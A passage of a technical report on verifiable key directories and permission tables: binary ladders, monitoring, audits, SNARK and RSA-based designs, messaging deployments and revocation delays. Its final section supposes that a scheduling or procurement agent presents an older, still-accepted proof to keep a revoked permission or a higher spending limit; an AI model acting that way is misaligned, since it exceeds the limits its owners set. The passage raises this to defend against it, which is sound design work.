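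### When a log and its monitors are enough

Some services use a log without a map. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a server where people can look up one another's public keys for age, a file-encryption program. The server keeps an ordinary database and a log. Whenever a user sets a new key, the server appends an entry to the log and records the entry's log position in the database. The entry contains a hash of the key and a disguised form of the user's email address. A lookup returns the key with an inclusion proof for that position, and the client verifies the proof before accepting the key.

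If somebody breaks into the server and gives out a false key for Alice, the client will reject it unless it is in the log, where Alice can find it by downloading the whole log and picking out the entries for her address. All of this, including protection against split views, took fewer than 500 lines of additional code.

Three witnesses protect against split views, and a client requires signatures from any two of them. This protection is limited because Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, operates both the keyserver and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could have the second witness sign one version of the log and the third sign another, then add its own signature to both. Meiklejohn and colleagues give a formula for the number of signatures a client needs, which is all three when one of three witnesses may be dishonest.

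Valsorda acknowledges two other limitations. Every monitor must download the entire log, which is acceptable for a small keyserver but not for certificate logs. An inclusion proof also doesn't show that a key is the latest one for its address. If Alice replaces a stolen key, the server can keep giving out the old one with a valid proof, and nothing unusual will appear in the log. He expects verifiable indexes to solve both problems and to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

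The Go checksum database, which records the hash of every published version of a Go software package, suffers less from the second limitation. The hash of a given version should never change, so an old entry should still be correct. But the database cannot efficiently prove that a list of a package's versions is complete, so a server could hide a release that fixes a security flaw.

A log with monitors is therefore enough when the main danger is a false entry, old entries stay valid, and somebody has the resources to read the whole log. The company's log is short enough to read, but its old entries do not stay valid.

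## Finding the latest version of a key and watching for false ones

A log-derived map overwrites the procurement limit whenever it changes, so the newest root holds no trace of a false limit that the operator added and then removed. To find it, somebody has to check every root in between. A versioned dictionary avoids most of that work by keeping every value. The server stores each new value of a key as a separate entry with its own version number, counted from 0. After entry 5 of the company's log, the dictionary has six entries:

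| Key | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement limit | 500 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Calendar permission | write | none | |
| Archive permission | read | | |

A revocation now adds a version with the value "none" instead of deleting anything. The procurement limit is 800 because version 2 is present and no later version is. The payment service needs proof of both facts. A proof that version 1 is present would mislead the service, just as the inclusion proof for entry 2 of the log did when it led the service to pay 1,500 dollars.

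Suppose the operator wants the payment service to see a limit of 5,000 dollars for an hour. It can add version 3 with that value, but to restore the old limit it has to add version 4 with the value 800. If nobody can remove versions, both stay in the tree, and the finance department finds them the next time it looks, even if that is months later.

### History binding and three layouts

Value binding only covers answers under a single commitment, and history binding extends it over time. Suppose the finance department verifies the history of a key k from epoch t₁ to epoch tₙ, which gives it a value v(t) for every epoch t in that period. If the payment service verifies a value v*(t) for k at one of these epochs, history binding requires that v*(t) = v(t). A successful oscillation attack violates this condition. According to Malvai and colleagues, history binding first appeared as the soundness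 definition of SEEMless, a 2019 design for directories of encryption keys. The property assumes that everyone has the same commitment for each epoch.

Any authenticated dictionary can provide history binding if the owner of a key looks it up in every epoch and the server includes the previous commitment in the hash for each new one, so that the server cannot leave out an epoch. The owner's work then depends on how the tree stores old values. The formulas below omit constant factors and use u for the number of versions of the key, T for the number of epochs since the last check, N for the number of leaves in the tree, and n for the number of keys.

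| Layout | Leaves for the procurement limit | Work to check its history | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value only | One leaf with 800 | One lookup per epoch | CONIKS |
| All versions kept | Three leaves with 500, 2,000 and 800 | (u + log T) log N | SEEMless, Parakeet |
| Full history in each leaf | One leaf that commits to the list 500, 2,000, 800 | u + log n | Mog, Keybase |

If the server publishes an epoch every hour and the finance department checks once a year, the department needs 8,760 lookups in the first layout. With separate versions, it needs the equivalent of about 16 lookups, according to the formula. With a full history in the leaf, it needs one lookup and the three values.

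The owner can safely avoid checking the key under every root only if somebody verifies in every epoch that the server has added to the history without removing or rewriting anything. Without such auditors, as in Mog, the owner still has to check every root.

Like value binding, history binding does not guarantee that a value is right. Read-write consistency is stronger because a lookup must return the latest value from the key's authorised writer. This requires writers to sign their changes and look after their signing keys. Malvai and colleagues consider this too much to ask of ordinary messaging users, which makes history binding the strongest suitable guarantee for a messaging directory. A company with a few managers could reasonably require signatures.

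### The IETF's two trees

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is working on a versioned dictionary for messaging services. In their November 2026 draft, McMillion and Linker combine a prefix tree with a log. They call the dictionary's keys "labels" to avoid confusion with the encryption keys stored as values.

Each leaf of the prefix tree represents one version of one key. A verifiable random function turns the key and version number into the leaf's position, which looks random, but the server can prove it is correct. The leaf contains a commitment to the value, and the server reveals the value only to those allowed to see it. Since versions 1 and 2 of the procurement limit have unrelated positions, a client has to look them up separately.

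Whenever the server changes the prefix tree, it appends the new root and a timestamp to the log tree. One log entry can cover any number of changes. Consistency proofs for the log tree show that old roots are still in place, but not that the server has carried every version over to the next prefix tree, so somebody has to check that too.

### The binary ladder

Proving that version 2 is present and version 3 is absent does not prove that version 2 is the latest, because a dishonest server could add version 5 to the tree without adding versions 3 and 4. It could then prove to the finance department that 2 is present and 3 is absent, and to the payment service that 5 is present and 6 is absent, under the same root. The draft allows version numbers up to 2^32 − 1, so the server cannot prove every later version absent one by one.

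McMillion and Linker use a fixed series of lookups instead, which they call a binary ladder. It begins with versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, each one less than a power of two, and continues until a version is absent. A binary search then narrows the gap between the highest version found and the absent one. For the procurement limit, the ladder has four lookups:

| Step | Version | Result | Possible latest versions afterwards |
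|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | present | 0 or higher |
| 2 | 1 | present | 1 or higher |
| 3 | 3 | absent | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 2 | present | 2 |

The number 3 comes up before 2 because 3 is the next number in the opening series, and 2 is the midpoint between 1 and 3. The draft's code and its worked example for a key whose latest version is 2 both give this order.

Each result determines the next lookup, so two ladders under one root could end in different versions only if some lookup showed the same version present in one ladder and absent in the other. Value binding rules this out. The server therefore can't claim that the hidden version 5 is the latest, because the ladder for 5 also looks up version 3 and requires it to be present. It also can't claim that version 1, with its limit of 2,000 dollars, is the latest, because that ladder has the same four lookups but must end with version 2 absent.

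The client doesn't need to send a separate request for each lookup, because the server tells it which version is supposedly the latest, and the client can work out from that which lookups to expect and what each result should be. The number of lookups in the ladder grows slowly with the version number. Version 6 takes six lookups (0, 1, 3, 7, 5 and 6), and version 1,000,000 takes 40.

For an agent that never had any permission, a single proof that version 0 is absent would be enough. But the draft defines no format for returning that proof in response to a search, because McMillion and Linker expect little use for it. This makes sense for a messaging service, where people normally look up contacts who have an account. Clients must reject a negative answer unless they follow a separately documented format, so the company would need to define one or record "none" as version 0 of every permission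 whenever it creates an agent.

### From one root to the newest one

A ladder finds the latest version of a key under one prefix root, but the log contains many roots. If each client checked only the newest root at the time of its search, the finance department would have to inspect every root to see what others had seen. The draft therefore directs everyone's searches through the same few log entries.

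To do this, it treats the log entries as a binary search tree. The root is the entry whose number is one less than the largest power of two no greater than the log's length. Applying the same rule to the entries on each side gives the root's children, and so on down the tree. In a log of 13 entries, numbered 0 to 12, the root is entry 7, its right child is entry 11, and the right child of 11 is entry 12. These three entries form the frontier, the path from the root to the newest entry.

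The operator also sets a reasonable monitoring window, which is roughly how often it expects owners to check their keys. Owners must check certain log entries, called "distinguished" entries. An entry is distinguished if its nearest ancestors to the left and right in the search tree have timestamps at least one window apart, and no entry above it is non-distinguished. If there is no ancestor on the left, the rule uses time 0, and if there is none on the right, it uses the newest entry's timestamp. This gives about one distinguished entry per window, and once an entry is distinguished, it stays distinguished.

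Suppose the company's server adds a log entry every six hours and sets the window to 24 hours. Entry 11 is distinguished because the entries that enclose it, 7 and 12, are 30 hours apart. Entry 12 isn't distinguished because it is only six hours newer than entry 11.

A search starts at the newest distinguished entry and follows the frontier to the end of the log. For the procurement limit, the payment service receives the complete ladder for entry 11, which covers versions 0, 1, 3 and 2. For entry 12, it receives only a proof that version 3 is absent. The draft lets the server omit the other three proofs because versions present in an earlier entry should still be present later. The server has to prove the absence of version 3 again because somebody could have added it after entry 11.

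The service also checks that timestamps never decrease along the log and that the newest timestamp is close enough to the service's clock. Timestamps determine which entries are distinguished, so two clients with different timestamps could skip different parts of the log and accept different values.

We estimate from the draft's formats that the reply is between 5 and 6 kB. In a prefix tree with a billion leaves, each of the five lookups needs about 31 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1 kB. The proofs for the positions of four versions take another 80 bytes each in one of the two standard configurations. Adding log entries more often makes the reply larger. With an entry every second and a window of one day, the frontier can have up to 16 entries after the newest distinguished one, and each adds about 1 kB.

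### How owners and contacts catch a false version

*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) defines the owner of a key as whoever makes all changes to its value or must learn of them. The owner of the procurement limit is the finance department, which checks every new distinguished entry with the ladder for the version it expects and raises the alarm if version 3 exists. A contact is anyone who looks the key up, such as the payment service.

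Suppose the operator adds a false version 3 with a limit of 5,000 dollars to the prefix tree of log entry 12. The payment service looks up the limit, gets a valid ladder and pays 4,000 dollars. Six hours later, the operator removes version 3 from the prefix tree and publishes the new root as entry 13. The finance department doesn't have to check entry 12, because it is not distinguished and never will be.

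But the payment service has relied on a version that is newer than the last distinguished entry, so it must keep a note with "entry 12, version 3" and come back later. When the log reaches entry 15, entry 13 becomes distinguished, because the entries that enclose it, 11 and 15, are now 24 hours apart. The payment service follows the path upwards from entry 12 in the search tree, ignores everything to the left, and stops at the first distinguished entry, which is 13. The server has to prove to it that versions 0, 1 and 3 are present there. The finance department checks the same entry:

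| Version 3 in entry 13 | Finance department | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Still present | Finds a limit that it never set | Receives the proof it expects |
| Removed | Finds version 2, as expected | Gets no valid proof and reports an error |

The operator cannot satisfy both. Checking takes the payment service little effort, since it deletes its note as soon as the distinguished entry passes the test. If the version it looked up was already in a distinguished entry, it doesn't need a note. With an outside auditor, contacts can skip this step as long as the auditor and the operator don't collude.

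When the owner sets a new value, it also checks the log entries before the one with the new version, to make sure that no other value appeared under the same version number. Otherwise the operator could show contacts a false version 3, replace it with the real one, and tell the finance department only about the real one.

All of this assumes that the finance department and the payment service see the same log. Consistency proofs alone do not expose a split view, so without a third party, clients must compare log roots directly with one another or fetch them again through a channel that hides their identity from the server.

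Monitoring detects a false version but does not prevent its use, so the 4,000 dollars are gone before anybody notices. For clients that often lose their stored data, McMillion suggests not using versions that are too new. The payment service could adopt this rule, but it should refuse or postpone the payment while it waits and must not fall back on the previous version. If the limit has just dropped from 2,000 to 800 dollars, the previous version would allow the payment that the company wanted to stop.

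### Owners who stay offline and clients that forget

If the finance department doesn't check for a month, the operator can leave version 3 in the tree the whole time. The payment service's check of entry 13 succeeds because the version is still there, and the service cannot detect that the limit is false. When the department resumes checking, it goes through the distinguished entries it missed and finds the false limit, but only after a month of payments.

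An owner who is away for longer may miss the change completely. To save storage, an operator may set a maximum lifetime for log entries, which must be longer than the monitoring window. Once entries pass that age, it can delete their prefix trees and most of the entries themselves. Even with an auditor, the rules allow the server to remove a version that has appeared in at least one distinguished entry. The operator could add version 3, wait until a distinguished entry includes it, and then remove it. An owner who returns before that entry expires can still find version 3 there, but after that she may find nothing. McMillion and Linker acknowledge that owners who are offline for longer than the maximum lifetime may miss malicious changes.

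Removing the auditor can also weaken the protection for owners who are offline. Malvai and colleagues describe two variants of OPTIKS, another versioned directory. With auditors, an owner discovers a key forged while she was offline as soon as she comes back online. Ghosh and Chase's variant without auditors guarantees only that she or the recipient will detect a false key issued while she is online, the next time both are online.

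Contacts also have to store data between lookups. If the payment service runs as a short program that starts afresh for every payment and stores nothing, it has no note about entry 12 and no earlier log root to compare with the current one. According to McMillion and Linker, a client with no memory generally gains nothing over one that only checks the server's signature and that of any third party. For web pages and similar clients, McMillion recommends having a third party run most of the directory while the service operator authorises each new version. For the company, a small database shared by all runs of the payment program would be simpler.

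### From CONIKS to WhatsApp, Apple and Signal

The main users of versioned dictionaries so far are messaging services. End-to-end encryption keeps a message secret from the service that delivers it, but the same service usually tells the sender which encryption key belongs to the recipient. A dishonest or hacked server can substitute its own key and read the messages. WhatsApp users can rule this out by scanning a QR code or comparing a 60-digit number with their contact, but they must repeat the check whenever the contact's encryption key changes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls in-person checks unwieldy for people with many contacts and group chats.

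CONIKS, a directory designed by Melara and colleagues, automated the check. Its tree holds only each user's latest encryption key, so the user's software has to look up that user's entry in every epoch.

SEEMless keeps all versions, so owners don't have to do a lookup in each epoch. It uses a second tree for expired versions instead of a binary ladder. The server proves that version 2 is current by showing that it is in the main tree but not in the tree of expired versions. The owner must check that the server has marked versions 0 and 1 as expired, because otherwise the server could still present either as current.

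Parakeet kept this approach but reduced the storage it needs and added a way to delete old data. According to the formulas of Malvai and colleagues, its lookups and history checks grow at the same rate as those of SEEMless. In OPTIKS, the work of checking a key's history no longer depends on the number of epochs, but the work of a lookup grows with the number of versions. This suits encryption keys, which seldom change, better than a spending limit that changes every day.

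WhatsApp's key directory is based on Parakeet. Meta (2023) announced the directory as an append-only record of each account's public keys. It uses an open-source library, the Auditable Key Directory, and according to Meta, anyone can verify the proofs that the directory is correct. Apple introduced contact key verification for iMessage in the same year, and Malvai and colleagues place both WhatsApp and iMessage in the audited transparency model. The email provider Proton also has a verifiable directory. It publishes the root hash in a certificate that a certificate authority signs, so the root appears in the public certificate logs.

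Signal has since added a similar check, described in its *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*. A user opens a contact's profile, goes to the safety number and taps a button, and a green checkmark appears if the check succeeds. The protection also depends on repeated checks by the contact's own app and on outside auditors. The auditors are Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*. Cloudflare has used the same infrastructure to audit WhatsApp's directory since September 2024.

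These deployments are evidence that large messaging services find versioned directories practical to run. They are weaker evidence that the same approach would work for spending limits, because a phone stores its owner's encryption key and can detect a false one by itself, while the finance department needs a reliable record of the limits it has approved to detect a false limit.

### What WhatsApp users make of it

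In *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025) studied how people understand WhatsApp's key transparency feature. They held 16 in-depth, semi-structured interviews with WhatsApp users in Germany, asking how they judge the security and privacy of chat apps, whether they see a benefit in key transparency, and how it affects their trust in the app and their use of it.

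Most participants knew what end-to-end encryption is, but they had more difficulty with the kind of attack that key transparency detects, in which WhatsApp's own servers put themselves between two users. Malvai and colleagues conclude from the study that ordinary users generally know too little for the feature to meaningfully raise their trust in WhatsApp, but think this may change.

Sixteen interviews in one country cannot measure how common this misunderstanding is, but the finding matters because the protection still depends on users at two points. At the time of the study, WhatsApp users had to start the "automatic" check themselves, and someone who doesn't see its purpose is unlikely to do so. If the check fails, Meta recommends comparing security codes by hand, but a user who assumes that the service itself can't be the attacker may take the warning for a technical fault and continue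 the conversation.

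## Checking that every update was allowed

An owner can skip checking most epochs of a versioned dictionary only if an auditor checks how the server changes the tree. In a sparse Merkle tree, the server sends the auditor one path per change. The auditor uses that path to compute a root from the old value, which must match the old root, and another from the new value, which must match the new root.

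### What a full audit costs

Checking M changes among N keys takes on the order of M log₂ N hashes. If 1,000 keys change in a directory of 2^30 keys, the proof contains 1,000 × 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 kB, plus the changed keys and their old and new values.

Many of these hashes are unnecessary because the paths share their upper nodes, and where two paths meet, the auditor can compute each one's sibling from the other. Leaving out the unnecessary hashes reduces the number to about 19 per change, or roughly 610 kB in total. For M random keys, the expected total number of hashes is about M × (log₂(N/M) − 0.9). The auditor computes about 20,000 nodes twice, which takes an ordinary processor well under a second.

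A client can easily keep up with such a directory, but if the directory publishes an epoch of this size every hour, a client who has been away for a year has to download 5.4 GB to catch up. Comparing only the first and last tree doesn't help much, even if the server never deletes anything. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries*, measured a 32 MiB proof that a prefix tree of 2^20 keys still contains everything it held at 2^19 keys. A lookup proof in the same tree takes about 640 bytes.

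For each changed leaf, the auditor checks the old and new contents against the rule. *VeRSA*, by Tyagi, Fisch and colleagues, uses a rule called the versioned invariant. Each leaf holds only the latest value and its version number, and the number must go up whenever the value changes. If the server raises the procurement limit for an hour and then restores it, the finance department finds the right amount at its next lookup, but the version number is 4 instead of 2.

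The auditor would accept both of these updates, because they follow the rule and she doesn't judge their content. She also doesn't see requests that the server ignored. If the manager revokes a permission and the server does nothing, the auditor has no change to check.

### Whether the right party asked

A dictionary can require authorisation for every change. The manager signs each change, the server stores the signature with the value, and the auditor rejects any change without a valid signature. The signed statement has to include the key and the version number, as in "procurement limit, version 2, 800". If it contained only the amount, the server could reuse the manager's old signature on 2,000 dollars.

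Signed updates make read-write consistency possible. Malvai and colleagues define this guarantee with two further operations. The server produces a proof that a particular change to one key took effect between epochs t and t + 1, and the writer verifies it. Suppose she has verified that she set key k to v₁, the update proofs for the following epochs are all valid, and somebody later verifies a lookup of k at epoch j with the value v₂. Then, except with negligible probability,

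v₂ = v₁, or a valid update between t and j set k to v₂.

With signatures, a valid update to the procurement limit is one that the manager signed. She has signed nothing since she lowered the limit to 800, so no other value can pass verification. Read-write consistency implies history binding, which implies value binding.

The guarantee requires both the signatures and the audit. Without an audit, the server could restore version 1 of the limit, 2,000 dollars, along with the manager's genuine signature on it. Malvai and colleagues describe this weakness in Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service whose users sign their own changes. A user can confirm that her update has reached the tree, but unless somebody audits the tree, the server can silently undo the update later.

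Verifiers also need to know the manager's public key. According to Malvai and colleagues, designs with many writers generally rely on an outside channel for this or trust the server. If clients trust the server to provide the key, it could give them one of its own and sign any limit.

### Counting changes to expose a rollback

Suppose the company's server receives two signed requests in one epoch, one for a new procurement limit and one for a new mail permission. It applies both, and also restores an old value of the archive permission. Each writer can verify her own change, so neither notices the change to the archive permission.

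In *Black-box Approaches to Authenticated Dictionaries*, Falzon, Malvai and Opel (2025) call a dictionary write-committing if its update proofs guarantee the exact number of changes. This property exposes changes that nobody requested. If there were two requests but three changes, one change had no request behind it. They also explain how to use the count in a compiler, a general recipe that turns one kind of scheme into another. The compiler takes a dictionary with history binding, adds signatures from the authorised writers, and checks after each update that the number of changes matches what the writers expect. The resulting dictionary has read-write consistency.

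In a sparse Merkle tree, the auditor can count the changes without extra work, because only the leaves that the server has shown the auditor can have changed. Malvai and colleagues find that the update proofs in the designs they survey also determine the number of changes, but whether this is true of every authenticated dictionary is an open question.

Falzon and colleagues also show how much the count helps when they use a dictionary to build a memory checker, which detects faults in a large untrusted memory. If the dictionary is write-committing, the checker adds only a constant-factor overhead to the dictionary. Their construction for dictionaries without this property has a logarithmic overhead.

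### Shorter audit proofs from pairings

Tomescu and colleagues wanted clients to audit the dictionary themselves, without downloading every change. They start from an accumulator based on pairings, which commits to a set A with the elements e₁ to eₙ as

acc(A) = g^((s − e₁)(s − e₂) ⋯ (s − eₙ)).

Here s is a secret number that nobody should know, like α in a Verkle tree. If a later set B still contains all of A, the polynomial for B is the polynomial for A multiplied by some quotient q. The server sends π = g^q(s), and the client checks that

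e(g, acc(B)) = e(π, acc(A)).

The proof is a single group element, however many entries the server has added. If an element of A were missing from B, the division would leave a remainder, so no such q would exist.

Proving absence directly in this accumulator takes time linear in the size of the set. Tomescu and colleagues therefore arrange the keys in a prefix tree and accumulate the prefixes. In a tree that contains only 0011 and 1011, no key begins with 01. One proof that the prefix 01 is missing covers the calendar permission 0110 and every other key beginning with 01. The server can compute this proof in advance.

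To limit the work of adding entries, the server keeps several trees whose sizes are powers of two and merges trees of equal size. Seven entries occupy trees of 4, 2 and 1, and adding an eighth merges them all into one tree of 8. Subset proofs show that the merged trees contain everything in the old ones, and the complete audit proof has logarithmic size as a result.

When a dictionary grows from 2^19 − 1 to 2^20 − 1 entries, the audit proof is 3.5 KiB, compared with 32 MiB for the prefix tree, and a client verifies it in 45 milliseconds. But the server does far more work. In a test of 8,192 additions on a machine with 64 virtual processors, adding an entry took 5.75 seconds on average. The fastest additions took 25 milliseconds, and the slowest, which triggered large merges, took an hour and a half. Adding all the entries in one batch reduced the average to 0.76 seconds. The lookup test on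 2^20 − 1 entries used 263 GiB of memory. Lookup proofs are also larger, at about 95 KiB for a key with 32 values among a million entries, and take 2.5 seconds to verify.

Tomescu and colleagues consider these requirements too high for practical use. Even if they were reduced, in a dictionary of a billion entries an owner would save bandwidth only if the server published more than about 50 epochs between her checks. She would receive 47 KiB per check, whereas a directory like CONIKS sends her 960 bytes every epoch.

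It also requires a trusted setup, whose parameters limit how many entries the dictionary can ever hold. It relies on a "knowledge" assumption too, which is roughly that anyone who can produce a valid commitment must know the polynomial behind it. This assumption is hard to test because refuting it requires proving that, for some attacker, every method of extracting the polynomial fails.

Merkle Squared avoids pairings and needs only a hash function and signatures from the writers. It also keeps a forest of trees that grow in chronological order, but the root of each tree commits to a prefix tree of that tree's entries. A log of 13 entries has trees of 8, 4 and 1, so a lookup searches three prefix trees. With just under a billion entries there can be 30 trees, and the paths through them total about 435 hashes, or 14 kB. According to Malvai and colleagues, updates and audits take (log N)² time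 on average but linear time in the worst case, when a new entry causes the whole forest to merge.

### Servers that prove their own updates

The server can instead run the audit itself and prove that it did so. In each epoch it produces a SNARK proving that the epoch's changes follow the rule and that the previous epoch's SNARK was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the whole history, so a client who has been away for a year verifies one proof instead of 8,760. Cryptographers call this technique incrementally verifiable computation.

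Tyagi and colleagues tested it on a Merkle tree and found that each changed key adds about 20,000 constraints to the circuit. Their design, VeRSA, replaces the tree with a dictionary based on RSA accumulators. Its update proof has constant size, so the circuit has just under 20 million constraints regardless of how many keys change. VeRSA's circuit is therefore smaller than the Merkle tree's when an epoch contains more than about 1,000 changes.

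A second version of VeRSA does not use SNARKs. As the directory grows, the server precomputes RSA proofs for ranges of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more epochs, and the client verifies a few of them. Tyagi and colleagues compared four designs on a machine with 32 processor cores. Their target was 60 updates a second, roughly the rate at which public certificate logs were growing.

| Design | Updates per second | What a returning client downloads |
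|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree, audited in full | 40,000 | The changes in every epoch |
| Merkle tree with SNARKs | About 1 | Less than 20 kB |
| VeRSA with SNARKs | 60 with one epoch every 30 minutes, at most about 400 | Less than 20 kB |
| VeRSA without SNARKs | About 90 | Less than 20 kB |

Clients verify any of the short proofs in under 100 milliseconds. Both versions of VeRSA rely on the strong RSA assumption and need a trusted setup to generate a modulus whose factors nobody knows. The version with SNARKs also needs a second setup and an assumption about pairings.

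The main drawback of VeRSA is slow lookups. Computing the lookup proofs for a million keys takes about three hours on one processor core. Meanwhile, the previous proofs go out of date, and the server has to bring each requested proof up to date. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten seconds, but they count only some 8,000 updates in the three hours, while their rate of 60 a second would give 648,000. If the work grows in proportion, a lookup late in the cycle could take 13 minutes, although more cores would shorten the cycle. The server also cannot prepare absence proofs for every possible key, so it has to collect requests for them and answer in batches. A calendar service that asks about a missing permission would have to wait for the next batch.

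Tyagi and colleagues conclude that VeRSA suits directories with millions of keys, such as app stores, but not those with hundreds of millions.

### How two clients' audits connect

Without SNARKs, VeRSA must prevent two clients from auditing separate histories. The server could show the finance department only the even epochs and the payment service only the odd ones, and each sequence could follow the rule on its own. A bulletin board that gives everyone the same root for each epoch does not prevent this, because neither client checks the step from an even epoch to an odd one.

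Each client therefore picks a few checkpoint epochs between her last audit and the present, using a fixed rule. The rule guarantees that any two overlapping periods have at least one checkpoint in common. Suppose the finance department audits at epochs 10 and 30. The payment service looks up the limit at epoch 20, when it audits everything up to that point, and audits again at epoch 40. The two parties share a checkpoint c₁ between 10 and 20, and another, c₂, between 20 and 30. Their separate audits then join into one chain:

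10 → c₁ → 20 → c₂ → 30

Version numbers never decrease along this chain. If the finance department sees version 2 at epochs 10 and 30, the payment service must have seen version 2 with the same value at epoch 20, or one of the audits or lookups fails. That failure may not occur until the payment service audits at epoch 40, long after it has paid.

### Verdict and newer proof systems

Unlike VeRSA, Verdict, the dictionary with indexed Merkle trees, also proves that each update was authorised. Tzialla and colleagues combine the trees with Phalanx, a SNARK that speeds up proving by exploiting the regular pattern of dictionary operations. Each tree has a fixed depth, and the server adds new trees when the existing ones are full, but lookups still take logarithmic time. Verdict relies on an additional assumption about pairing groups, known as SXDH. In experiments it scaled to dictionaries with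 millions of keys, with overheads that Tzialla and colleagues describe as modest.

The VeRSA measurements date from 2022, and SNARKs have improved quickly since then, so one update a second is probably too low an estimate for a Merkle tree today. But in 2026, Malvai and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether general-purpose SNARKs can replace auditors with acceptable overhead.

### Fraud proofs

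Another way to spare clients the audit is to send them evidence only when something is wrong. The server commits to intermediate roots within each epoch, for example after every ten changes. An auditor who finds a faulty change sends clients the group of ten that contains it, with their paths and the roots before and after them. Clients can then confirm for themselves that the second root is wrong. In a tree of a billion keys, this evidence takes about 10 kB instead of 960 kB.

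Al-Bassam and colleagues, who designed this for blockchains, assume that every client is connected to at least one honest party that checks everything, and that messages arrive within a known time. A client has to wait that long before she can take the absence of a fraud proof as evidence that an update was allowed. The server could also publish a root and withhold the changes behind it, so that nobody could construct a fraud proof. The design therefore includes a second kind of proof, in which clients request random pieces of the data to check that it is available.

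### Who will do the auditing

Most deployed dictionaries still depend on auditors who check every change. Their work grows linearly with the number of changes, and they almost always find nothing. Malvai and colleagues point out that this makes auditors hard to reward. Several auditors should check the same changes in case one is dishonest or careless, but an auditor who approves every epoch without checking is hard to tell from one who checks. Most designers leave this problem open and hope that companies, non-profit organisations and hobbyists will volunteer, as they do for certificate logs.

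Ghosh and Chase point out in *Weak Consistency mode in Key Transparency* that an auditor the server pays has a motive to please the server, and that anonymous requests can overwhelm a server that offers its audit data to anyone who asks. A smart contract on a blockchain could check each update, but Tyagi and colleagues expect high transaction fees.

An auditor who finds an invalid root can't assume the server is dishonest, because a software bug or a randomly flipped bit in memory can make an honest server publish one. Malvai and colleagues call for new threat models that let an honest operator recover its reputation after such an error without letting a dishonest one escape blame.

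Ghosh and Chase let OPTIKS, the versioned directory, run without auditors. The server keeps its existing data structures, so the same directory can serve clients who rely on an auditor and clients who don't. A client who doesn't has to do more work. She records every value she looks up and the epoch in which she saw it. At the end of any epoch in which she has made a lookup or an update, she asks the server for the version histories of her own key and of every key she has ever looked up, at a series of checkpoints since her last check. She verifies that each key's history at one checkpoint begins with its history at the previous checkpoint, and that the histories are consistent with the values she recorded.

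A payment provider that has looked up 200 agents, each with ten versions of its limit, would receive ten presence proofs and one absence proof per agent at every checkpoint. A proof is typically 1 kB in a tree with a billion entries, so each checkpoint would require 2.2 MB of proofs.

The guarantee is also weaker, since it covers only false values that the server gives out while the owner is online. Ghosh and Chase's formal definition also requires the recipient to make a check at the same time as the owner's check or later. If the payment service pays once and never returns, the false limit may go undetected. Ghosh and Chase leave open whether companies will accept this.

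*Consistency-or-Die* (Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, 2024) has users approve the directory's commitments, and reports that this can run in the background on mid-range phones, even with billions of users. Malvai and colleagues suggest that the approach could be extended to auditing, but say this needs further study.

The dispute matters much less for a small table. If the company has about a thousand keys and makes 100 changes a day, a full audit needs roughly 100 × 10 hashes, or 32 kB, a day. The payment service can run the audit itself, and has good reason to if it would have to refund payments above the limit.

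## How recent a proof is, and simpler ways to answer the same question

An audit shows that every change followed the rules, and a lookup proof shows what the table contained at its checkpoint. If the manager revokes a permission one minute later, the agent can still present a valid proof that it has the permission. Laurie and Kasper saw this as a basic difference between revocation and certificate logs, because a client checking revocation needs a recent status.

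### Three delays

Suppose the operator of the company's log-derived map sets a cutoff every five minutes. The operator takes all log entries up to the cutoff, spends two minutes building the tree, and publishes a checkpoint stamped with the cutoff time. The calendar service accepts checkpoints up to ten minutes old. The scheduling agent has its calendar permission back, and the manager revokes it again at 12:01.

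| Time | Event | Minutes since the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cutoff, with the permission still in the table | |
| 12:01 | The manager revokes the permission | 0 |
| 12:02 | The operator publishes the checkpoint stamped 12:00 | 1 |
| 12:05 | Next cutoff, with the revocation in the log | 4 |
| 12:07 | The operator publishes the checkpoint stamped 12:05 | 6 |
| 12:10 | The calendar service stops accepting the checkpoint stamped 12:00 | 9 |

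The revocation waits four minutes for the next epoch and two minutes for the build. The calendar service then accepts the older checkpoint for another three minutes, for a total of nine. If the manager had revoked the permission just after 12:00, the wait for the next epoch would have been five minutes and the total ten.

With epochs of length P, a build time B and an acceptance window W, the longest possible delay is

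P + B + (W − P − B) = W.

The acceptance window alone therefore determines how long services can keep accepting a revoked permission. Publishing every minute instead of every five doesn't shorten this time unless the services also shorten their windows.

The window must be at least P + B, which is seven minutes here. Just before 12:07, the newest checkpoint is stamped 12:00. With a five-minute window, the calendar service would reject every proof it received from 12:05 to 12:07, and for two minutes of every five after that. The window should be a little longer than seven minutes to allow for slow networks and inaccurate clocks. If a very large map has a new revision only every 30 minutes, the window would have to be longer than half an hour.

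These figures hold only if the stamp shows the time of the cutoff. If the operator instead stamped the checkpoint with its publication time, 12:02, a calendar service with a ten-minute window would accept it until 12:12, and a revoked permission could pass for up to 12 minutes.

New permissions also have to wait for the next epoch. A company can avoid this by giving each agent a signed credential and using the tree only for revocations. A new credential then works at once, with a proof that it is absent from the tree. *Merkle Tree-Based Revocation Mechanisms for Verifiable Credentials* favours this arrangement because a tree of revoked credentials changes only when one is revoked, while a tree of valid credentials changes whenever the issuer adds one. The operator still has to sign a new checkpoint regularly, even if nothing has changed, so that clients can tell whether the checkpoint they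 have is current.

### The oldest acceptable proof

At 12:08 the scheduling agent could fetch a new proof, but the newest checkpoint would show that it has no permission. It can keep its access by presenting the proof from 12:00, which the service will accept for another two minutes. A service that always fetched the newest proof itself would have detected the revocation at 12:07. Letting the agent choose the proof therefore extends its access by three minutes, and with a window of one hour it would extend it by 53.

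The procurement agent also has a reason to present an older proof after its limit is cut, since that proof shows the higher limit. If its limit has just been raised, it will fetch the newest proof without being asked. A service should therefore treat an old but still acceptable proof with some suspicion.

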